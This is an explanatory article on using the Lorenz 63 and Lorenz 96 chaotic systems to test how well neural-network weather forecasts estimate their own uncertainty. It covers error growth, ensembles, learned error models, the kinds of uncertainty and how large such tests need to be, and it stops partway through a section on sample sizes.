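# Testing neural-network forecast uncertainty on Lorenz systems

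## Chaos, weather forecasts and the Lorenz equations

The Lorenz systems are small sets of differential equations that the American meteorologist Edward Lorenz devised, from 1963 onwards, to study the limits of weather prediction. Their solutions are chaotic, meaning that two solutions that start almost the same soon become completely different. Researchers now use these equations to test neural networks that make forecasts, especially those that estimate how wrong a forecast is likely to be. An ordinary computer can quickly produce a very long record of a Lorenz system, and researchers know the system's true state exactly, which they never do for the atmosphere.

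### Chaos and the growth of errors

A system is deterministic when its present state fixes its whole future. Chaos is irregular behaviour in such a system, with no randomness in the equations. *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow* (Lorenz, 1963) proved that a solution is unstable if it keeps returning close to its earlier states but never settles into repeating them. A stable solution would follow its old course each time it came back near an old state, and so would repeat itself. When a solution is unstable, a second solution that starts beside it will eventually move away from it. Since every measurement of the present state contains some error, Lorenz concluded that an acceptable forecast of the exact state in the distant future may be impossible. Lorenz did not use the word "chaos" in 1963; it came later (Science News, *Born half a century ago, chaos theory languished for years*).

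The long-run statistics of a chaotic system can still be predicted. *Prediction of chaotic dynamics from data* (Magri, Novoa and Özalp, 2026) defines the attractor of a system as the set of values that a solution takes in the long run. A solution that has reached the attractor stays on it, though it visits some regions more often than others. The climatological distribution, or invariant measure, describes how often each state occurs over a very long run. The systems considered here are ergodic, meaning that this distribution is the same whatever the starting point. Climate is a familiar example. Nobody can say whether it will rain in London on a given day next April, but the share of April days with rain is well established. A small disturbance can completely change the state on a particular day while barely changing the long-run statistics.

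The Lyapunov exponent, written λ, is the average exponential rate at which a very small error grows. If δ(0) is the size of the error at the start, then its size after a time t is roughly

δ(t) ≈ δ(0) · e^(λt)

and λ is the long-time limit of (1/t) · ln(δ(t)/δ(0)) for an infinitesimally small first error. A negative exponent means that errors die out and the system comes to rest. Zero goes with a periodic orbit, and a positive value is the usual sign of chaos. A system of N variables has N exponents, which describe stretching and shrinking in different directions, but the largest one soon dominates, because almost any small error has at least some component in the fastest-growing direction. To measure it, Magri and colleagues run two solutions from nearly the same state, plot the logarithm of the distance between them, and take the slope where the plot is straight. The plot is often ragged.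 For Lorenz's 1963 system their average over ten random perturbations gives 0.929, while their calculation of all the exponents together gives 0.905.

Forecast error cannot grow exponentially forever, because the attractor has a finite size. The error stops growing, or saturates, when the forecast and the true state differ as much as two states picked at random from the attractor. If a variable has standard deviation s in the climatological distribution, the difference between two independent values has variance s² + s² = 2s², so the typical error levels off at s√2. Always forecasting the long-run mean gives a typical error of only s. Beyond a certain lead time (how far ahead the forecast is for), a single run of perfectly correct equations is therefore a worse guess than the long-run mean.

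### Lorenz 63

Lorenz wanted a very simple example of irregular deterministic flow, with which to examine whether very-long-range weather forecasting was feasible. He started from equations that Barry Saltzman had derived for convection, the overturning of a layer of fluid with a warm bottom and a cool top. In some of Saltzman's runs all but three of the variables died away, and those three fluctuated without any apparent period. Lorenz kept only the three:

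dX/dt = σ(Y − X)

dY/dt = rX − Y − XZ

dZ/dt = XY − bZ

X measures the strength of the overturning motion, and its sign gives the direction in which the fluid turns. Y is the temperature difference between the rising and sinking fluid. Z measures how far the vertical temperature profile departs from a straight line. In the equation for X, the temperature difference drives the motion and viscosity slows it. The term rX represents the motion carrying warm fluid up and cold fluid down, and −XZ represents the weakening of this effect as the profile distorts. The product XY is the heat transport that creates the distortion, while −Y and −bZ represent heat conduction, which reduces both the temperature difference and the distortion. The products XZ and XY are essential because a linear system that loses energy under constant forcing ends in a constant state.

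The standard parameters are σ = 10, r = 28 and b = 8/3. The Prandtl number σ is the ratio of the fluid's kinematic viscosity to its thermal diffusivity, r is the strength of the heating relative to the level at which convection begins, and b depends on the shape of the convection cells. For these values of σ and b, steady convection becomes unstable at r = 24.74, and Lorenz chose r = 28 to be slightly above that value. The system, now usually called Lorenz 63, is a good model of chaos, but Lorenz warned that so few variables could not be expected to resemble the real fluid when convection is strong.

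Lorenz ran the equations in steps of 0.01 time units on a Royal McBee LGP-30 computer, which took about a second per step. The solution first came close to steady convection in one direction and oscillated about it with slowly growing swings. Near step 1,650 it crossed to the neighbourhood of steady convection in the opposite direction, and then went back and forth between the two at seemingly irregular intervals. The attractor has two lobes, one for each direction, and is extremely thin. Any small volume of states shrinks at the rate σ + b + 1, or 13.67, which agrees with the sum of the three exponents that Magri and colleagues report: 0.905, practically zero, and −14.572. A small cloud of possible states stretches along one direction and flattens far more quickly along another.

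A passage in Lorenz's 1963 paper anticipates the use of machine learning on these equations. Lorenz listed the successive peaks of Z and found that each peak determined the next almost exactly, along a tent-shaped curve. He wrote that an investigator who did not know the equations could build an empirical forecasting scheme from such data. A neural network trained on Lorenz 63 output is a scheme of this kind, with a more flexible curve, and it also amplifies errors in its starting values. In Lorenz's idealized version of the curve, the slope is 2 or −2 everywhere, so an error in one peak doubles by the next. The peaks in his printed results are on average about 0.75 time units apart once the irregular crossings have begun, which is close to the doubling time of 0.77 (ln 2/0.906) implied by the Lyapunov exponent.

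Researchers have measured that exponent very precisely. *Machine-Precision Prediction of Low-Dimensional Chaotic Systems from Noise-Free Data* (2025) gives 0.90642, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.90628 to 0.90655, from 100,000 repetitions that began at random points of the attractor. An earlier value in the literature is 0.905630. With 0.906, the time in which an error of 0.001 reaches a size of 1 follows from

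0.001 · e^(0.906t) = 1, so t = ln(1000)/0.906 ≈ 7.6 time units.

If the initial error is ten times smaller, at 0.0001, it takes ln(10,000)/0.906, or about 10.2, time units to grow to 1. Each tenfold improvement in the observations therefore adds only about 2.5 time units. An error of 1 is still modest on this attractor, where X is 8.5 and −8.5 in the two states of steady convection. To compare different systems, researchers often measure time in Lyapunov times. One Lyapunov time is the reciprocal of the exponent, or about 1.1 time units in Lorenz 63.

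The calculation uses an average rate of error growth, but the rate varies between forecasts because some parts of the attractor stretch errors much faster than others. If the rate were the same everywhere, one number for each lead time would describe the uncertainty of every forecast, and a neural network could not improve on it.

### Lorenz 96 with one scale

Nothing in Lorenz 63 corresponds to weather moving from one place to another. Lorenz presented a system that does have this property in September 1995, at a seminar of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental forecasting centre. ECMWF's *Annual seminar on predictability* lists the talk, and the text later became a book chapter, Lorenz's *Predictability* (2009). The model is called Lorenz 96 after the year of the original proceedings. *On the Lorenz '96 Model and Some Generalizations* (Kerin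 and Engler, 2020) describes it as a test problem for numerical weather prediction that has since been widely used in research on data assimilation, the estimation of the current state from observations.

The simpler version has a single kind of variable, and each variable obeys

dXⱼ/dt = (Xⱼ₊₁ − Xⱼ₋₂)Xⱼ₋₁ − Xⱼ + F.

The variables form a ring, with the last next to the first, and stand for an unspecified quantity, perhaps temperature, at equally spaced points around a circle of latitude. Lorenz and Emanuel (1998), in *Optimal Sites for Supplementary Weather Observations*, used 40 variables and mostly F = 8, which have become the usual settings. They knew of no way to derive the equation from atmospheric physics, but chose it as one of the simplest systems that treats all its variables alike and shares some general properties with atmospheric models. The product term imitates advection, the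 transport of a property by the flow, and moves energy around the ring without creating or destroying any. The term −Xⱼ represents friction and heat loss. The constant F represents outside forcing, without which all the variables would decay to zero.

The ring's behavior depends on F. The state in which every variable equals F is steady, but it becomes unstable once F exceeds about 0.9. Between that value and F = 4, disturbances grow into a regular train of eight waves that drifts westward. Above 4, the pattern is irregular in space and chaotic in time. At F = 8, individual highs and lows still drift mostly westward, but a local error spreads eastward and encircles the ring after about 14 days. This eastward spread was an important reason Lorenz and Emanuel adopted the model.

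The equation contains no days, so the "days" in that sentence come from an assumed conversion. The coefficient of the friction term is 1, so a variable affected only by friction would shrink by a factor of e in one time unit. Lorenz and Emanuel assumed that this decay takes five days in the atmosphere, so one time unit represents five days. Small errors in the model double in 0.42 time units, or 2.1 days, which is close to the doubling time in some large atmospheric models of the period. Lorenz and Emanuel took this comparison from Lorenz (1982), *Atmospheric predictability experiments with a large numerical model*, which measured the differences between ECMWF's operational forecasts made for the same day at different ranges. Later papers usually justify the five days by the match in doubling times alone, but the match is loose. With F = 10 the doubling time falls to 1.5 days, and Lorenz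 and Emanuel found that value compatible with large models too. A "day" in Lorenz 96 is only a name for 0.2 time units, so a ten-day forecast covers two time units, in which a small error doubles nearly five times.

At F = 8 each variable has a mean of 2.3 and a standard deviation of 3.6, so errors saturate at 3.6 × √2, or 5.1. Lorenz and Emanuel added 0.0001 to one variable and compared the resulting solution with the original. The two looked identical on a graph for about a month, then diverged quickly and evolved independently for the last four months. Under the exponential law, an error of 0.0001 takes a similar time, about 33 days, to grow to the saturation level.

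Errors can also grow in more directions in Lorenz 96 than in Lorenz 63. *Travelling waves and their bifurcations in the Lorenz-96 model* (2017) notes that the 1963 system has only one positive Lyapunov exponent, while Lorenz 96 has several for suitable settings. With 40 variables and F = 8, it has 13, and its attractor has a fractional dimension of about 27. An uncertainty estimate for this system therefore needs to describe where on the ring the errors lie and which errors tend to occur together, as well as how large they are.

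### Lorenz 96 with two scales

The atmosphere contains both large weather systems and small, short-lived ones, such as the convection in a thunderstorm. The two-scale version of Lorenz 96 represents this by giving each slow variable Xₖ its own group of J fast variables:

dXₖ/dt = −Xₖ₋₁(Xₖ₋₂ − Xₖ₊₁) − Xₖ + F − (hc/b) · ΣYⱼ

dYⱼ/dt = −cb · Yⱼ₊₁(Yⱼ₊₂ − Yⱼ₋₁) − cYⱼ + (hc/b) · Xₖ

The sum runs over the fast variables in the group of Xₖ, and the Xₖ in the lower equation is the slow variable whose group contains Yⱼ. Without the sum, the upper equation is the one-scale model. The fast variables form their own ring, and their advection term has the index order reversed. They lose energy c times as fast as the slow variables, and b sets the ratio between the sizes of the slow and fast variables. The constant h sets the strength of the coupling, which transfers energy between the two scales without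 changing the total. Since the lower equation has no forcing F, all the energy of the fast variables comes from the slow ones.

Arnold, Moroz and Palmer (2012), in *Stochastic Parametrisations and Model Uncertainty in the Lorenz '96 System*, used 8 slow variables with 32 fast variables each, or 256 fast variables in total. They set F = 20, h = 1 and b = 10, and tried both c = 10 and c = 4. Kühbacher, Crommelin and Kilbertus (2026), in *Decomposing Ensemble Spread in Lorenz '96 With Learned Stochastic Parameterizations*, adopted the same settings with c = 10. With c = 10, the coupling factor hc/b is 1 and the factor cb in front of the fast advection is 100. The slow variables have a standard deviation of 5.07 in this configuration, so their errors saturate at about 7.2. Both papers still treat one time unit as five days.

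Lorenz suggested that the fast variables represent convective events and the slow ones larger weather systems. Researchers can use this setup to build a deliberately imperfect forecast model. The full equations represent the real atmosphere, while the forecast model keeps only the eight slow variables and replaces the missing sum with a formula, called a closure or parameterization. No formula that uses Xₖ alone can be exact, because the same value of Xₖ occurs with many different values of the sum, as Arnold and colleagues found when they plotted one against the other. They regard c = 10 as the easy case because the fast variables then run on a clearly separate timescale. The c = 4 case is harder but more realistic, since the atmosphere has no such gap between scales. In a system with several scales, smaller errors can also grow faster, which is the butterfly effect in the strict sense.

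### How weather centres make a forecast

An operational forecast begins with observations from ground stations, balloons, aircraft and satellites. These observations are imperfect and leave large gaps, especially over the oceans, so a weather centre combines them with its previous forecast for the same hour. This process is called data assimilation, and its result, the analysis, is the best available estimate of the atmosphere's current state.

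Lorenz and Emanuel used Lorenz 96 to simulate a simplified version of this cycle and study where aircraft should make extra observations. They treated 20 of the 40 points as land and 20 as ocean, and took one long solution as the true weather. Every six hours they observed all the land points and one ocean point, with a small random error. They replaced the six-hour forecast with the observation at each observed point and kept the forecast elsewhere. From each resulting analysis, they ran the equation forward to ten days, with F reduced by 5% to imitate a faulty model. Over five simulated years, observing the ocean point where the analysis was probably most wrong worked better than observing the point to which a chosen forecast was most sensitive. Real forecasting centres instead weight the forecast and the observation according to their expected errors, and let an observation correct the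 state at neighbouring points too.

A physics-based model then computes a forecast from the analysis. It divides the atmosphere into grid cells and steps the equations for wind, temperature, pressure and moisture through time, using approximations called closures for processes smaller than a cell. Because the analysis contains errors and the model is imperfect, weather centres run the model many times from slightly different starting states, often with random changes to the model itself. These forecasts form an ensemble, and the standard deviation among its members is the spread.

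ECMWF's *Chaos and weather prediction* (2002), a set of lecture notes, describes three five-day forecasts from December 1996 that came from the same ensemble but disagreed about a cyclone near the British Isles. One had two weak areas of low pressure to the west and south, another had a more intense cyclone southwest of Cornwall, and the third kept the cyclone out at sea. The third came closest to what happened, but nobody could have known this on the day the forecasts started. Forecasters could, however, see from the ensemble that the cyclone's position was in doubt. Such a warning is useful if large spread goes with large errors and if the ensemble is calibrated, meaning that events given a 30% chance occur about 30% of the time.

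### AI weather models and reanalyses

An AI weather model is a neural network, trained on past weather, that forecasts the global atmosphere. It takes the state at one moment, or at two successive moments, and predicts the state some hours later. Feeding the output back in extends the forecast by another step. The network learns from data how the atmosphere changes instead of solving explicit equations of motion. Once trained, it runs in minutes on a single processor, whereas a physics-based model needs a supercomputer, so large ensembles require much less computing. Most AI weather models still start from an analysis produced by conventional data assimilation.

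A deterministic AI model, such as Google DeepMind's GraphCast, gives one forecast for each starting state. Developers usually train such a model to minimize its squared error, and the forecast with the smallest expected squared error is the average of everything that might happen. At long lead times that average is smooth. Storms whose position is uncertain blur into a weak depression, and the forecast no longer looks like weather that could occur. In Lorenz 96 the same training, if it worked perfectly, would reduce the long-range error from 5.1 to 3.6, the error of always forecasting the mean. However, a single forecast still wouldn't show how far it can be trusted.

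A probabilistic AI model represents the range of possible outcomes. Some designs output the parameters of a distribution, such as a mean and a standard deviation for each variable. Others, including Google DeepMind's GenCast, take random numbers as an additional input, so each draw yields a different, sharp forecast and many draws form an ensemble. Training then has to reward the distribution as a whole, because a network would minimize squared error by ignoring the random numbers.

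Both kinds of model need decades of global weather data in a uniform format, which raw observations do not provide. The usual source is a reanalysis, which a weather centre produces by running one fixed version of its data assimilation system over many years of archived observations. ECMWF's ERA5, the most widely used, gives hourly estimates of the global atmosphere from 1940 onwards. Keeping the system fixed avoids the jumps that upgrades cause in an archive of daily analyses, although the observing network still changes. ERA5 is still an estimate, and its errors are largest where observations are few. When researchers train a network on ERA5 and then score it against ERA5, part of the measured error comes from the reanalysis, and errors that the forecast and the reanalysis share do not show up.

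## What forecast uncertainty is and what a learned error model learns

A forecast error is the true state minus the forecast state, whatever the cause. In a Lorenz system, researchers can calculate it exactly, but only afterwards. When a forecast starts, the best they can do is describe the distribution of possible errors, which is the forecast uncertainty. The mean of this distribution is the bias, which a forecaster can correct for, and its standard deviation is the typical size of the error that remains.

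### Where forecast errors come from

A forecast can go wrong because it starts from the wrong state or because the model has the wrong equations. Sacco, Ruiz and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of Machine Learning Techniques for Forecast Uncertainty Quantification*, write this as follows. Let x be the true state now, and let M stand for running the model up to the chosen lead time. Then

true later state = M(x) + δ

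where M(x) is the forecast that the model would make from the exact state, and δ is the accumulated effect of the model's errors along the way. The forecaster has only the analysis, a, so the actual forecast is M(a). The forecast error is therefore

ε = [M(x) − M(a)] + δ.

The difference in brackets comes from the imperfect initial state and is zero when the analysis is perfect. The term δ is model error, which is zero when the model's equations are perfect.

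Model error accumulates because the system amplifies old errors while the model adds new ones. For example, suppose a one-variable model doubles the difference between two states at every step, and its equations are wrong by 0.1 per step. After three steps, the first error has doubled twice to 0.4, the second has doubled once to 0.2, and the third is still 0.1, so the accumulated error δ is 0.7. In a Lorenz system, the growth factor and the new error both vary with the state, so δ does too.

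In practice the two sources overlap, because a weather centre uses its model to estimate the initial state. Palmer (2005), in *Global warming in a nonlinear climate*, points out that a model cannot properly represent an observation of weather smaller than its grid cells, however accurate the instrument. Some of the error in the initial state is therefore due to the model. Researchers can avoid this overlap in experiments on Lorenz systems by starting an imperfect model from the exact true state, or a perfect model from a state that contains errors.

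At long lead times, the system's own variability limits both contributions. Kühbacher and colleagues list this internal variability as a third source of uncertainty, but treat it as a fixed property of the attractor when they divide up an ensemble's spread. They ran the full two-scale Lorenz 96 system from slightly perturbed states, with perturbations of 0.25, or 5% of the climatological standard deviation. The distance between runs grew exponentially for about two time units and levelled off after three or four. The perturbations changed how soon the runs separated but not their final distance.

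Model error still matters after that point, because a model with the wrong equations settles onto the wrong attractor. In *What Uncertainties Do We Need for Dynamical Systems?*, Sale, Bülte and colleagues (2026) therefore expect errors in the initial state to dominate at short lead times and errors in a model's parameters and structure at long ones. The incomplete models that Kühbacher and colleagues tested all fluctuated slightly less than the full system, so their ensembles could never spread quite far enough.

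### Why the uncertainty depends on the state

Lorenz's 1963 equations show why errors grow faster in some parts of the attractor than in others. Let (u, v, w) be an error in (X, Y, Z) that is small enough for its squares and products to be negligible. The equations then give

du/dt = σ(v − u)

dv/dt = (r − Z)u − v − Xw

dw/dt = Yu + Xv − bw.

The coefficients depend on the current state (X, Y, Z), so the same small error grows at different rates from different states. In a linear system the coefficients would be constant, and a given error would grow equally in every forecast.

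Small errors grow at very different rates near the system's different steady states. With the standard parameters, a small error near steady convection oscillates and grows at a rate of 0.09 per time unit, so it takes more than seven time units to double. Near the motionless state, where X, Y and Z are all zero, the rate is 11.8, and an error doubles in 0.06 time units. The Lyapunov exponent of 0.906 lies between these two rates.

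Palmer illustrated this dependence with three small rings of initial states, all with the same initial uncertainty, at different places on the Lorenz 63 attractor. The first ring hardly grew as it passed from the left lobe to the right, so a forecaster could have predicted the change of lobe with certainty. The second spread so much that a forecaster could have given only a probability of changing lobes. The third expanded very rapidly.

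### How a small uncertainty grows

As long as errors stay small, a simple rule carries their whole distribution forward. Let the matrix G contain the growth over the forecast, so that an initial error e becomes Ge. A covariance matrix has the variance of each component on its diagonal and the covariances between components elsewhere. For errors with a mean of zero, it is the average of e·eᵀ over all the errors that might occur, where ᵀ means that rows and columns change places. Let A be the covariance matrix at the start. At the end, the covariance matrix P is the average of (Ge)(Ge)ᵀ, which equals G(e·eᵀ)Gᵀ. Since G is the same for every possible e, it can come outside the average:

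P = G A Gᵀ.

Palmer (1999), in *Predicting uncertainty in forecasts of weather and climate*, gives this rule as a way for data assimilation to account for the day's weather when weighting a short forecast against the observations.

If a map doubles errors in one direction and halves them in the other at each step, the growth factors after three steps are 8 and 1/8. Independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each direction then have standard deviations of 0.8 and 0.0125. The variances change from 0.01 each to 0.64 and about 0.00016, so a round cloud of possible states becomes long and thin.

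The variables in a forecast rarely line up with the growing and shrinking directions. Suppose they are the sum and the difference of the two components in the example, each divided by √2. Both variables then have a standard deviation of 0.57, and their errors have a correlation of 0.9995. One variable is therefore practically never 0.57 too high while the other is 0.57 too low, but someone who knew only the standard deviations would think this quite possible. Sacco and colleagues nevertheless estimate only the variances, because most users of forecasts need only the likely error of each variable.

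Random model error adds another term. If each step introduces an independent error with covariance Q, and G now stands for the growth in a single step, the rule becomes

P(next) = G P Gᵀ + Q.

If the example also has a new error of 0.1 in each direction at every step, the final standard deviation is 0.92 instead of 0.8 in the growing direction, and 0.115 instead of 0.0125 in the shrinking direction. Over three steps, model error adds little to the uncertainty in the growing direction, but it accounts for almost all of it in the shrinking direction because the initial error has decayed.

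Forecast error can become large even in directions where it shrinks on average. *Data assimilation for chaotic dynamics* (Carrassi, Bocquet and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment on linearized error growth in a ten-variable Lorenz 96 system, in which six of the ten Lyapunov exponents were negative. The experiment added model error with a variance of 1 every 0.1 time units. In the two directions that decayed most slowly, the error variance averaged about 808 and 28, because both directions went through periods of rapid growth. The larger figure is far above what is possible on the real attractor, since errors in a linear calculation never saturate, but it shows that the average rate is a poor guide to the error at a given moment.

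The linear rule fails once the squares and products of the errors matter, which Palmer says happens after one to two days for weather systems about 1,000 km across. The rule also requires a lot of computation, since the covariance matrix of a model with ten million variables has 10¹⁴ entries. Ensembles avoid both problems by running the full model from a sample of initial states, but the sample can be too small. Palmer cites work by Martin Ehrendorfer in which about a hundred members could be too few to describe the forecast distribution of even a three-variable system once the linear rule fails.

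### When the forecast distribution splits in two

A mean and a covariance describe the position, width and tilt of a cloud of possible states, but they cannot show that the cloud has split into separate groups. In Lorenz 63, such splits happen near the motionless state. A solution descending close to the Z axis, where X and Y are both zero, must turn to one side or the other, and a tiny difference determines which. Because the equations stay the same if X and Y both change sign, two states on exactly opposite sides of the axis follow mirror-image paths.

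If the analysis lies on the axis and opposite errors are equally likely, half of the possible states move toward positive X and half toward negative X, and by symmetry the mean of X stays at zero. When one group has an X of about 8.5 and the other about −8.5, the forecast distribution has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about 8.5. Both values are correct, but a normal distribution with these values gives a 36% chance that X lies between −4 and 4, where there are hardly any possible states. Its most likely value is zero, which means no overturning, although the fluid is almost certain to be overturning strongly in one direction or the other.

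If the analysis lies slightly to one side of the axis, the groups have unequal sizes. Palmer's 2005 article treats one lobe as dry weather and the other as rainy, and describes a golfer who gets soaked after hearing only the most likely forecast, which was dry. The golfer needed the probability of rain, and an error bar would not have helped much.

A forecast distribution can also narrow before it splits. Palmer describes an experiment by Leonard Smith and colleagues in which a cloud of states on the Lorenz 63 attractor first spread out, then contracted as it crossed a region where small errors decay, and finally split. An estimator that had learned only that uncertainty increases with lead time would miss both the contraction and the split.

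A cloud of starting states can split even when the system is not chaotic. Sale and colleagues scattered 1,000 starting states of a damped pendulum across the boundary between swinging back and going over the top, and some swung back while the rest went over. When they placed the cloud well inside the boundary, it shrank without splitting as the pendulum came to rest.

Some neural networks fail in the same way as the normal distribution. In a test in *Multimodal Scientific Learning Beyond Diffusions and Flows* (2026) on a system with two possible regimes, every member of one ensemble of networks predicted a value near the mean, where the true probability was low. A mixture-density network, which represents a forecast as a weighted sum of several simple distributions, captured both regimes. On Lorenz 63, a network of this kind used separate components for the two lobes, although its training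 did not specify that there were two. The problem is less severe for the slow variables of Lorenz 96, because their climatological distribution has a single peak and is close to normal. A mean and a standard deviation therefore describe their long-range forecasts reasonably well.

### The two meanings of "learned error model"

Researchers use "learned error model" for two different things. Wu, Levine and colleagues call them external and internal error models in *Learning About Structural Errors in Models of Complex Dynamical Systems* (2024).

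An external error model predicts the error of a finished forecast. It takes the forecast as input, sometimes at several lead times, and gives a correction, a standard deviation or both. Researchers train it on an archive of past forecasts, each paired with the state that followed or with an analysis of that state. In the notation above, it learns about ε, which includes the effect of the imperfect initial state, so it has something to learn even if the forecast model's equations are perfect.

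An internal error model adds a missing term to the forecast model's equations as the model runs. It takes the current state, and perhaps some earlier states, and outputs a correction to the rate of change. In the two-scale Lorenz 96 system, this correction is the effect of the fast variables on each slow one, so the closures of the previous section are internal error models if they are learned from data. An internal model learns the new error that arises at each step, which the equations then turn into δ. It would have nothing to learn if the equations were perfect, and it contains no information about errors in the analysis.

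External and internal models also need different training data. Past forecasts and their outcomes give an external model direct examples of the error. The missing term in an internal model is harder to observe. One method is to calculate the rate of change from successive states, subtract the part that the known equations explain, and train on the remainder. This requires frequent and very accurate data. Kühbacher and colleagues used noise-free states 0.005 time units apart. If each of those states had an independent error of 0.01, the calculated rate of change would typically be wrong by 0.01 × √2/0.005, or about 2.8. The alternative is to run the model with a trial version of the term, compare the results with observations or long-run statistics, and adjust the term until they agree. Wu and colleagues do this without using the model's derivatives.

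An external model can be wrong when a forecast differs from those in its archive, or when an upgrade to the forecast model changes the errors. Wu and colleagues add that it does not separate errors with different causes, cannot easily be made to satisfy physical laws such as the conservation of energy, and cannot improve quantities outside its training data. An external model trained to reproduce an ensemble's spread also reproduces the ensemble's faults. However, it can work without access to the forecast model's internals, and it cannot make the forecast model unstable because its output never goes back into the forecast.

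An internal model's output changes the next state, which is also its next input, so small errors can compound. Wu and colleagues note that a term trained directly on examples often makes the simulation unstable even when it fits those examples accurately, and that there is no systematic way to prevent this. Training the term by running the whole model helps, because it favours terms that keep the simulation stable. A good internal term can also improve quantities that were not used in its training.

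Neither kind necessarily describes the uncertainty fully. An internal term without randomness changes the forecast but still produces only one forecast from each initial state. An external model that gives only a standard deviation can warn of a large error without showing what else might happen. Palmer (2018), in *The ECMWF Ensemble Prediction System*, makes this criticism of 1980s attempts to predict whether each forecast would be good or bad. In October 1987 a violent storm struck southern England after a forecast of fairly quiet weather. A warning that the forecast was probably unreliable would not have led anyone to expect hurricane-force gusts, whereas a reliable ensemble could have included the storm among its members.

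### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Machine-learning researchers also classify uncertainty by whether more information could remove it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the process itself, so no amount of data removes it. The usual example is the result of a fair dice throw. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, such as not knowing whether the dice is fair, and more data can in principle reduce it.

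Lorenz 63 contains no randomness, so by these definitions all uncertainty about its future is epistemic. In *Chaos and Stochastic Models in Physics*, Caprara and Vulpiani (2016) distinguish determinism, which depends on the system alone, from predictability, which depends on what the observer knows. They add that the probabilities in a chaotic system are not subjective, even though they describe incomplete knowledge. Two forecasters with the same equations and the same distribution of initial errors will calculate the same probability that the system's state ends up in the left lobe.

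However, "more data" can mean either a larger archive of past forecasts or more accurate observations. Suppose that a network forecasts Lorenz 63 from observations with an error of 0.001. A larger archive helps it learn the distribution of outcomes more accurately but does not narrow that distribution. With the network's inputs fixed, the remaining uncertainty is aleatoric. A better instrument would narrow the distribution, so for someone who can buy one, the same uncertainty is epistemic. Sale and colleagues similarly conclude, in general terms, that whether a source of uncertainty is aleatoric or epistemic depends on the task and on how the researcher has set up the model.

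A deterministic system with an exactly known starting state has only one future, so a particular forecast made with perfect equations and a perfect initial state has no uncertainty. Kühbacher and colleagues call internal variability irreducible even under these conditions, which is true only of the range of states that the system visits over a long run. The climatological distribution describes someone's uncertainty only when they have no useful information about the current state.

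More data does not always reduce epistemic uncertainty. A linear equation describes a pendulum's small swings almost exactly. Sale and colleagues point out that no amount of data from such swings would reveal the linear model's main defect, which is that it cannot represent a pendulum going over the top. The missing information is in states that the data do not cover.

### Whether unresolved variables count as noise

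The fast variables of the two-scale Lorenz 96 system are a harder case. The full system is deterministic, but in a model that has only the slow variables, the effect of the fast ones appears as scatter around any closure.

For a closure that uses only the current value of one slow variable, this scatter is noise. More training data improve the estimate of an average effect but do not reduce the scatter. With 10,000 independent examples, a researcher can estimate the average to within about a hundredth of the scatter, and with a million, to within about a thousandth. Kühbacher and colleagues saw this when they fitted a cubic closure with Bayesian statistics, which gives a range of plausible coefficients. They had so much data that the plausible curves looked like a single line, with the data still scattered around it.

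Different inputs can reduce the scatter, though. Bhouri and Gentine (2022), in *History-Based, Bayesian, Closure for Stochastic Parameterization*, argue that past values of the slow variables contain some information about the fast ones, and that leaving them out makes a process look more random than it is. Similarly, two readings of the pendulum's angle in quick succession show how fast it is moving, which a single reading cannot do. Some of the apparent noise in a closure therefore comes from leaving out past values, and all of the noise would disappear if every slow and fast variable were known exactly.

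Weather centres cannot observe every cloud, so they often have good reason to treat unresolved processes as random. Palmer's 1999 paper describes an ECMWF scheme that multiplies the output of the closures by random factors between 0.5 and 1.5. In four two-day forecasts for the western Pacific that differed only in these factors, one produced an intense tropical cyclone in the west, one produced an intense cyclone in the east, one produced both and one produced neither. Palmer distinguishes this uncertainty from uncertainty about the average effect of unresolved processes, which forecasters can represent by combining models with different closures. Better measurements of average cloud behaviour would bring those models closer together, but the effect of the clouds on a particular day would still vary around the average.

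## Why small chaotic systems are used and how the tests are designed

To judge whether a forecast's stated uncertainty is right, a researcher must compare many forecasts with what actually happened. Weather provides too few cases, and each recorded outcome is itself an estimate. A researcher can use a Lorenz system to produce as many exact cases as the test requires.

### The case for a small system

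A single forecast provides almost no evidence about whether its error bar is correct. Suppose a network predicts a standard deviation of 2 and the error turns out to be 3. If the errors are normally distributed, one at least that large occurs 13% of the time even when the standard deviation is correct. Researchers need many errors, each known accurately, to show that the standard deviation is too small. Sacco and colleagues had these in their Lorenz experiments, where they scored every forecast against the true state. For real three-day forecasts of sea-level pressure over the South Atlantic, they had to score against analyses instead.

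A researcher can also calculate what the uncertainty should have been. In Lorenz 63, this means running the equations for a very long time, collecting the states that would have produced nearly the same observations, and following each one forward. The states they reach form the correct forecast distribution for someone who has only those observations. This is impractical with 40 variables because the system hardly ever returns close to an earlier state, so researchers instead draw initial states from a data assimilation system and run the true equations from each. A standard deviation calculated from N runs has a typical relative error of about 1/√(2N), which is 10% for 50 runs and 1% for 5,000. However, more runs do not correct for badly chosen initial states. Sacco and colleagues ran 50-member ensembles with the true equations, which were still too narrow at lead times of one and two time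 units. They suspected that their data assimilation had misjudged the initial uncertainty.

A Lorenz system also lets researchers separate errors in the initial state from errors in the equations, which nobody can do completely in a full weather model. Kühbacher and colleagues chose the two-scale Lorenz 96 system largely for this reason.

Finally, small chaotic systems take very little computation to simulate. Chattopadhyay, Hassanzadeh and Subramanian (2019), in *Data-driven prediction of a multi-scale Lorenz 96 chaotic system using deep learning*, computed 100 million steps of a three-scale Lorenz 96 system with 584 variables. They equate one time unit with 3.75 days, so their simulation corresponds to about 5,100 years of weather.

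### How many forecasts a test needs

Consider a network that gives a 90% interval with each forecast. Its coverage is the share of cases in which the true value falls inside the interval, and for a calibrated network this is 0.9. In a test with n independent forecasts, the measured share varies around 0.9 with a standard deviation of

√(0.9 × 0.1/n) = 0.3/√n.

About 95% of such tests give a result within 1.96 standard deviations of the true coverage. For that margin to be one percentage point,

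1.96 × 0.3/√n = 0.01, so n = 58.8² ≈ 3,460.

Weather forecasts for consecutive days are not independent, because the same high- or low-pressure system may affect them all. With one independent case every ten days, collecting the 3,460 cases needed for a one-point margin takes about 95 years. The ERA5 reanalysis, which begins in 1940, is shorter than that, and a network needs most of it for training. A three-point margin requires only 384 cases, or about ten and a half years, but is too coarse to distinguish 90% coverage from 88%. The forecasts with the widest intervals matter most, and checking only the widest tenth to within one point would take ten times as long, or about 950 years.

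Averaging over many places eases the problem. Suppose each forecast covers m places, and let ρ be the average correlation between two places in whether the interval contains the true value. The number of forecasts needed is then multiplied by

(1 + (m − 1)ρ)/m.

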